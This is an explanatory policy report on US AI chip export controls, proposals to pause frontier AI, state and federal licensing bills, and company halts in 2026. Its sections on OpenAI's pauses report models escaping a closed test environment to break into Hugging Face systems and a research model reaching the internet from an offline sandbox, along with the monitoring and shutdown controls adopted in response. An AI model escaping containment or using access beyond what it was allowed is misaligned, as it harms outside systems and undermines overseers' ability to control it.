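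Officials disagreed about the purpose of the controls. In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the United States was a couple of years ahead of China in AI and chip design, and added, "No way are we going to let them catch up" (quoted in CSIS, 2025). This aim is broader than keeping chips out of weapons programmes, and it leaves little room for approving sales. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversaw the Bureau of Industry and Security in January 2026, said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to a bureau press release. Trump emphasised jobs, manufacturing and benefits to taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Both administrations could pursue their aims under the same statute because it lets officials set the review policy.

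Some members of Congress wanted tighter limits. Representative John Moolenaar criticised the decision to resume H20 sales and proposed a standard that would allow only chips slightly better than those Chinese companies could make themselves, according to Tom's Hardware. American companies could then compete with Chinese chips while giving buyers little they could not get at home. Officials would have to keep reassessing Chinese production, and they could misjudge it. In November 2025, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove introduced a bill to prohibit fees tied to export licences and require refunds of any already collected, according to LegisTrack's *BIS License Fee Prohibition Act* (2025).

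The Institute for Progress, a think tank, made a different argument against H200 exports. It estimated that if the supply of high-bandwidth memory cannot grow, making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's more powerful B200s. The United States would then lose 1.7 times as much processing power as China gained. The January rule is meant to prevent such losses by prohibiting exports that delay American orders, but it relies first on the exporter's own certification.

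### Did the controls slow Chinese developers?

Critics argue that the controls have helped China build the competing chip industry they were meant to hold back. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* reports that China responded by "doubling down" on its subsidised chip industry, which could produce technology that surpasses today's best. ITIF warns that broad restrictions isolate American companies and give Chinese rivals an opportunity. The Council on Foreign Relations, however, argues that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, cannot catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should remain.

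Both sides may be right over different periods, since a shortage can slow Chinese developers now while giving domestic chipmakers customers and a reason to improve. The critics' case is harder to test because China already subsidised its chip industry before 2022 and might have sought independence from American suppliers anyway. China's apparent rejection of the H200 could mean domestic chips are good enough, or that Beijing is willing to accept worse ones for a while to support its own industry.

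Some evidence suggests that the controls would slow Chinese AI developers more if they were harder to avoid. Moonshot, one of those developers, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One company's forecast is weak evidence about the whole industry. Chinese developers' progress since 2022 is also a poor guide to what a complete ban would have done, because for most of that period they could legally buy chips such as the H800 and H20 or rent better ones abroad.

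### Rented chips

The 2023 rule stopped Chinese companies from freely buying restricted chips for their foreign subsidiaries, but CSET pointed out at the time that they could still rent the same chips from cloud providers. The government closed this gap three years later with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026.

An exporter now needs a licence to ship chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at a combined processing score of 12,000,000. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. The rule adds up the chips in data centres that are linked to work as one, so an operator cannot stay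 under the limit by splitting them among connected buildings.

Data centres that already provided this much computing power to such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The government also began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that they would be diverted to China. Qualifying American-owned recipients are exempt.

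The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the remote access rule, not the Bureau of Industry and Security, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen that happen before. The bureau had loosened its policy on the H200 in January, and ten months later other parts of the same administration used the bureau's powers to tighten the controls elsewhere.

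The November rule also repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and some AI models that the Biden administration had issued in January 2025. The bureau had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that system, so companies had little reason to obey it during the 18 months it remained in the regulations. The repeal removed the export category for AI model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, though a separate 2026 order reportedly restricted Anthropic's models.

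### Smuggling and the bills before Congress

Chinese buyers can also get restricted chips illegally, through smugglers or intermediaries in third countries. These sales go undetected under a licensing regime unless sellers and customs officers check where the chips go. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. Newsweek reported that Huang said Nvidia had complied with the controls, and that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by the company. The testimony is significant because Nvidia has a commercial interest in playing down the problem, but it does not establish how many chips reach China this way.

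Smuggling complicates the case for both stricter and looser rules. Tighter licensing raises the price Chinese buyers will pay smugglers, while looser licensing could move some of that trade into legal channels, where the government can test the chips and record the buyers. But a legal route doesn't always replace an unofficial one. In New Orleans, police kept using Project NOLA after the council gave them a legal way to request searches. Chinese buyers may likewise prefer smugglers if a licence comes with a cap, a tariff and checks on who uses the chips.

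As of December 3, Congress was considering stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill, and lawmakers were seeking Trump's approval before moving ahead, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*. If Congress wrote a presumption of denial into law, the bureau could no longer quickly drop it. Officials would still decide which applications overcame it, unless Congress also took away their power to approve any.

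## Calls to pause frontier AI and the laws that followed

American chip controls limit who can train frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day. Since 2023, campaigners have asked governments to stop all such training, at least temporarily. State legislators have mostly passed transparency laws, which let developers release models without approval. By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would let the government block a dangerous model. One would require federal approval before each release.

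### Four proposals for a pause

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. In October 2025, it organised a one-sentence statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform people at essentially all mental work. A month later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a bill to stop the construction of data centres.

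| | What would stop | For how long | What would allow a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | No condition |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | No end date | Broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in |
| MIRI draft treaty, 2025 | Training above a computing limit, and research that advances towards superintelligence | No end date | AI development can proceed without catastrophic risk |
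| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, 2026 | Building and upgrading AI data centres | No end date | New laws, including one that requires federal approval of AI products before release |

The letter's signatories, who included Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, wanted developers to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols that would make their systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". But training could have resumed after six months even if the protocols were unfinished. The letter also did not define "more powerful than GPT-4", and researchers had no agreed measure of a model's power. The signatories asked companies to pause voluntarily, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not. No leading developer paused, and Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, that July.

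The 2025 statement sets no end date, but it is vaguer about what to prohibit. Inspectors can see a training run, but developers may recognise superintelligence only after they have produced it, so a government would have to decide which training runs and experiments to forbid. It would also have to decide who judges whether scientists agree. A poll could measure public support, but some researchers will dissent from almost any claim about safety, and the statement doesn't specify how much dissent would rule out a consensus.

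MIRI's researchers turned the prohibition into a limit on computation. Their treaty would forbid training runs of more than 10^24 operations, and developers would have to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 and accept monitoring. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly twenty times the limit, so the treaty would forbid training GPT-4 again. The United States and China would lead the coalition of signatories, which would verify compliance by tracking AI chips and checking how they are used. A fixed limit weakens as researchers learn to do more with the same computation, which is one reason to restrict research as well. Restrictions on research would be much harder to verify, because a small team can work on an algorithm without a large number of chips.

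Data centres are easier to find. The Sanders bill would cover any site where a company develops or runs AI models "at scale", which it does not define. It would also cover any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or equipment to deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. Existing sites could keep running, so a company could go on training models with the chips it already had. The sponsors' stated aim was to "slow down the development of AI" rather than halt it, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

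Before construction could resume, Congress would have to pass laws that require federal approval of AI products, share the economic gains with workers, and give communities the power to reject a data centre, among other things. One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. Until then, the Commerce Department would have to ban exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. Hardly any country has such laws, so the export ban would apply to many countries besides China.

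The bill combines worries about superintelligence, jobs and electricity prices, which could widen its support. But it also sets many conditions for ending the moratorium, and a single unmet one could keep it in place after Congress had met the others. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (WRTV, 2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber. Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version on June 24 (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Cy McNeill of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said a moratorium "risks rationing access to digital services" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

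### Is a pause with a restart condition already a licence?

If an activity is banned until a condition is met, somebody must decide whether it has been met. Suppose governments adopted the 2025 statement and appointed a panel of scientists to judge whether a consensus existed. Developers would send the panel evidence, argue about what counts as safe, and offer safeguards in return for permission. Because the panel could lift the ban, it would have much the same power as an agency that issues permits. On this argument, campaigners who accept a restart condition have already accepted a licensing regime and are only negotiating how strict it should be. The Sanders bill strongly supports this argument, since its moratorium could end only after Congress had created a licensing regime for AI products.

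The default and the burden of proof can still differ enormously. Suppose half of the experts think a proposed model is safe to build and half do not. Under the 2025 statement, building it would stay illegal because there is no consensus. Under a licence with a deadline, the developer can go ahead if the agency fails to decide in time. If the law requires the government to prove that the model is dangerous, the developer can probably go ahead too. The experts know the same amount in each case, so the different outcomes come from how the law treats doubt.

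A licensing regime can also make doubt count against the applicant if officials adopt a presumption of denial, as they did for chip sales to China. But officials can loosen such a policy on their own, as they did for the H200 chip, while changing a condition in a statute or treaty would require many more people to agree.

Pauses and licensing can also fail in different ways. Somebody decides once whether a pause's restart condition has been met, and if it has, every developer can resume, including careless ones. A licensing authority can approve one company and refuse another, but it faces pressure from every applicant and has many chances to make a wrong decision. This is a reason to want both, and the 2023 letter's signatories asked for new regulatory authorities as well as a pause.

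Of these pauses, the one in the Sanders bill is therefore the closest to a licence. The pause in the 2023 letter was not a licence, because it had no test to pass. Whether the superintelligence statement and the MIRI treaty amount to licensing depends on who would judge the condition and how much doubt would block a restart. Legislators who write licensing bills have to answer those questions, which campaigners could leave open.

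### From licensing proposals to transparency laws

OpenAI, the industry's best-known company, supported licensing in 2023. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that May that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says that OpenAI "openly advocated" licensing at the time. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body that would license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models.

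Some critics suspected OpenAI of wanting a barrier to entry, which fits the theory that licensing favours incumbents. But OpenAI's position changed, and by May 2025 Altman was telling senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. OpenAI was a bigger incumbent by then, so on that theory it should have supported licensing more. Perhaps supporting a licence carried little risk while Congress was far from passing one, or perhaps Altman had changed his mind about the risks of regulation. Congress passed no licensing law. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill in September 2026.

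California came closer to restricting models directly. Senate Bill 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down completely and hire outside auditors. The bill would also have banned them from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer that broke this rule, but SB 1047 was not a licensing regime because no official had to approve a release in advance.

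OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. OpenAI argued that Congress, not the states, should regulate the risks of frontier models. Anthropic asked legislators to limit California's power to penalise developers before harm occurred. After legislators amended the bill, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

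Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new frontier model, tell the state about serious safety incidents, and protect whistleblowers. It does not prohibit releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

New York's RAISE Act lost a similar prohibition. The version legislators passed in June 2025 barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the act close to SB 53 and signed it that December. Illinois has since enacted its own law, SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as centring on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

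Laws of this kind are much weaker than licences. Suppose a developer's tests suggest that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, but the developer believes its safeguards are good enough. Under a licensing regime, an outside authority would have to approve the release first. Under SB 1047, the developer could have released the model without approval, but the attorney general could have argued in court that the risk was unreasonable. Under SB 53, the developer can release the model if it follows its own published framework and reports honestly. California can punish the developer for violating that framework, but it can't punish the developer because the framework is too weak.

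### The bills of December 2026

Federal legislators became more ambitious after warnings from AI companies' employees and a summer of what *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls "rogue AI incidents". By December 4, they had three bills before them: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Anthropic had been circulating a rival draft, which Politico published in October.

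| | Approval before release | Power to block a model | Limits on capability growth | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Required | Government can refuse approval | None reported | Stronger state laws stand |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators test models before internal or external use; models must meet federal standards | Commerce secretary can block release | Regulator can require limits on growth in capabilities or in development inputs | Stronger state laws stand |
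| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Not required; independent organisations evaluate models, with no binding federal safety standards | Government can block dangerous models | None reported | Stronger state laws stand |
| Anthropic's draft | Not required; evaluators certify themselves | Commerce Department must persuade a federal court | No cap reported, but includes provisions on automated AI research | Overrides state laws on frontier AI |

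The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on December 3 according to Targeted News Service, would create a full licensing regime. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The 2023 letter was about training, but the Act's approval requirement applies to release, so a company would build a model before asking for permission to release it.

That order matters if the main danger comes from models that developers use internally, for example to do AI research. The SAFE AI Act addresses this by placing government evaluators inside AI companies and testing models before internal use as well as release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues infer that CAISI could use these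 powers to ban fully automated AI research.

Part of what the pause campaign demanded has therefore become a condition that a regulator may impose. The 2023 letter quoted OpenAI's suggestion that the most advanced projects might one day limit how fast they increased their computing power. The SAFE AI Act would let officials enforce such a limit but would not require them to.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would also take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those parts would begin in about July 2028, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt models almost immediately. In her office's release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs described this power as "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate danger. The act is the only one of the three with formal support from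 both parties, since Maloy is a Republican.

The FRONTIER Act shows how quickly legislators' views on state law have changed. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft by Trahan and Republican Representative Jay Obernolte. The draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but harmful on balance because it would override so many state laws. Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026).

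Obernolte and Trahan's July version, the first named FRONTIER, was still meant to avoid a "patchwork" of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not formally joined the revision, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

State legislators may not wait for Congress. On December 7, California lawmakers introduced a package that includes safety standards, emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026). A federal law overriding state rules on frontier models could prevent such a moratorium, so the last column of the table may matter as much as the others.

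### What developers lobbied for in 2026

OpenAI wants a single national regime led by the federal government. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, the company argues that no state can fully provide the expertise and resources needed to test the most advanced systems. Its June plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, presents the state laws and the companies' voluntary commitments as a foundation for federal law. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that OpenAI also wants to override state laws on the same risks.

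OpenAI's plan would require models to be evaluated before release, but the evaluators could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if they missed the deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the requirement would therefore be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. The institute also criticises the plan for mentioning liability for severe harm only as a principle, without a workable standard. Some supporters of testing do not want the government to go further. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that having a civilian agency run the tests was the way to ensure they do "not become a licensing regime".

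Anthropic published one set of proposals and privately promoted another. In a June framework, Anthropic (2026) said governments should ultimately be able to "block or deter" the deployment of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. It offered several options, from letting an agency prohibit new deployments to requiring the agency to go to court. It suggested licensing evaluators and assigning some of them at random so that companies could not pick the most lenient. It also said Congress should override state laws only if it enacted a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework.

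Four months later, Anthropic representatives were quietly pitching lawmakers on a weaker draft bill, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The draft let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to show a court a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

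Officials could not use the procedure in Anthropic's draft to stop a model even if they knew it was about to enable a cyberattack that would cost $600 million and injure nobody. The draft's thresholds for stopping a model match the figures in California's laws, but SB 53 uses those figures to define which risks developers must assess and disclose.

The court would have decided "without deference" to the government or the evaluators, and would have had to consider the harm that a blocking order might cause. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not also tell judges to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim argues that the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law, because it would prevent state courts and legislatures from suspending one on grounds of catastrophic risk.

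Requiring the government to go to court to block a model would protect every developer from political retaliation, including those a future administration might dislike. Anthropic had good reason to fear an official who could block its models at will, because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk after it refused to drop its limits on military use. Mowshowitz thinks this fear explains the draft. A court requirement would also slow the government down when a model really was dangerous. To limit the delay, the June framework suggested temporary orders that would lapse unless a court upheld them.

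An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft included "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). After the criticism, the company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Hashim also says the draft has better provisions on company security and the risks of automated AI research than the July FRONTIER Act.

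Some of the same companies' leaders say they would accept a pause if others did too. The findings of the Sanders bill cite Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had paused. They also quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. These statements commit the companies to very little while there is no agreement to pause, but they would make it awkward for either company to oppose one. OpenAI twice paused some of its own training in 2026 without waiting for its competitors.

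## Pauses that took effect in 2026

No government or group of companies has paused frontier AI development across the industry, but several halts took effect at individual companies in 2026. In June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, and the company withdrew them from everyone. OpenAI paused some of its own training in the summer and stopped work on its most capable models for eleven days in the autumn. New rules about when work may proceed followed all three halts.

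### OpenAI's summer pause

In July, OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided case by case which work could safely resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

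On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the break-in, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's internal safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*. The policy requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development of a model at that level, even if the company never plans to release it. Fortune (2026) describes this as a commitment to pause development while the company works out further safeguards, and reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

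OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results on practice tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The company kept its largest planned run on hold, and many Astra workloads stayed paused until they met stricter security requirements. OpenAI gave safety and alignment research priority in moving to more secure environments. It said the changes had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring alone uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it covers.

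The pause was partial, since smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) said of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither is stopping." Outsiders also had little chance to check the two-week pause, because OpenAI seems to have announced it only after it was over. OpenAI had, however, disclosed earlier in August that it was pausing some work, and it voluntarily told the White House that Astra's release would be late.

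### The September halt

On September 20, a research model gained limited internet access from an environment that was supposed to keep it offline. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and added two independent layers of blocking.

OpenAI described its new rules on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds a timeline of the September incident. OpenAI's monitoring system detected the model's behaviour within 15 minutes, and staff began checking the alert three minutes later. They stopped the job about two and a half hours after that.

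Under rules OpenAI published in August, staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was false. If the September alert had that priority, staff took roughly five times as long as the rules allowed. One incident is weak evidence, but it suggests that people hesitate to interrupt an expensive training job even when instructed to.

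OpenAI has since relied less on human judgment. Its systems now stop a job automatically if they detect that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also use a central system called Control Room to cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. If Control Room fails, frontier research jobs lose their model output too.

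### Reviews before each stage

OpenAI now takes a model through three stages: research, use by its own staff, and release to outsiders. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment training alone to prevent harm. Staff use is much riskier because the model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before allowing it, OpenAI tests how the model behaves and how easily people can monitor its reasoning. Before public release, the company runs more evaluations and publishes results. For its most capable models, it also brings in outside testers.

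Suppose a model passes the first review, but monitoring later detects it sending confidential files to an unauthorised address while an employee is using it. OpenAI says it reviews such alerts before releasing a model, so they could stop the release. A single review at the end might miss the problem, because test conditions rarely resemble months of ordinary work.

On September 28, while its most capable models were still idle, OpenAI also proposed, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which is a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about a system's risks. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make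 them as rigorous for AI as in those industries.

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue training, as a strict licensing regime would. But OpenAI has not settled what evidence would be enough, and it will judge that evidence itself. Under the Preparedness Framework, a group of OpenAI leaders makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can approve or reject. A board committee oversees those decisions.

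### The June order on Anthropic's models

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners working on cyber defence.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. "Until further notice", the company would need an individual licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The requirement applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees, and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a note by the law firm Spencer Fane.

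Anthropic could not reliably verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The order was legally a licensing requirement that left Americans free to use the models, but in practice it worked as a complete ban for two weeks, until the government let some organisations back in.

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The order came after the government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

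Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company's own tests found several less capable models could do the same things. On the day of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that applying this standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had an interest in playing down the finding, but the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not weigh the two accounts.

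### The legal basis

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds for the order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports if there is an unacceptable risk that those exports will reach foreign military intelligence.

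The department gives that notice privately, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. It sends similar letters fairly regularly to American chip companies about specific customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world, which was unprecedented.

It is also doubtful that using a model remotely counts as an export. When someone in Canada asks Fable 5 a question, the answer crosses the border but the model stays on its servers. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill that would let the department regulate such access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded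 its authority. The department withdrew the order within weeks, so the case may be moot.

The process was also unusually quick. In a June 18 letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice procedure in the 2018 act. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

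### How access returned

Senior Anthropic executives negotiated with Lutnick and other officials, who said the government would lift the restrictions once Anthropic had addressed the government's security concerns, according to Fortune (2026). On June 26, Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place and dropped the licence requirement for sharing Mythos 5 with a list of approved organisations (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, while Mythos 5 returned only to the approved organisations at first.

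Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks dangerous requests. It stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If they thought that of the old safeguards, it is unclear how much risk the halt removed.

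Lutnick's June 30 letter, which Reuters saw, set out Anthropic's commitments. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic also promised expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release.

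The order therefore ended in something close to a general permit. Anthropic no longer needed a licence for each foreign user, but it had to meet conditions to keep serving them, and the government could enforce those conditions by restoring the ban. The conditions also applied to models Anthropic had not yet built.

In late June, OpenAI accepted a similar limit without being ordered to, releasing GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at the government's request. "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal," its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote. An executive order that month had created a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government early access to their models for up to 30 days. The scheme was voluntary, but OpenAI probably had more reason to agree while Anthropic's models were offline.

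### Who could end each halt

The questions that separate a ban from a licence also bring out how differently the two companies' halts worked.

| | OpenAI's pauses | The order on Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| If nobody decides | Work stays paused | Foreign nationals stay barred |
| Who decides | OpenAI | The commerce secretary |
| What must be shown | Workloads meet OpenAI's new security requirements | The government's security concerns are resolved; no published standard |
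| Can approval be withdrawn? | Yes, by OpenAI | Yes, by the Commerce Department |

Both halts would have continued if nobody had acted. OpenAI was losing research time but could end its own pause whenever it judged the work safe. Anthropic was losing customers under an order it could not end, and the officials who could end it had no deadline.

OpenAI had better information than outsiders but was also more tempted to restart early. It brought in the security company CrowdStrike to help investigate the July break-in, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published independent reports, but no outside body had to approve the restart. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that frontier developers "largely set their own rules" on risk.

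The Commerce Department was independent of Anthropic, but its order shows why a company might fear an official with broad discretion. Anthropic could not know in advance what would satisfy Lutnick, and no rival faced the same restriction. Some observers suspected retaliation because the Pentagon had already designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic still said the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Its experience in June may be another reason the bill it circulated that autumn would have required officials to persuade a court first.

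### Halts at one company

These episodes weaken the objection that nobody can stop a frontier system quickly. On the evening it received the order, Anthropic withdrew a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It could do so because customers used the model through servers run by Anthropic or its cloud partners. A developer that had published its model's weights could not have recalled the downloaded copies.

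None of the 2026 halts tested the harder problem of stopping several rivals at once. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other models remained available while Anthropic's were offline. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic paused some of its training around the end of the summer, but there is no sign that it coordinated this pause with OpenAI's.

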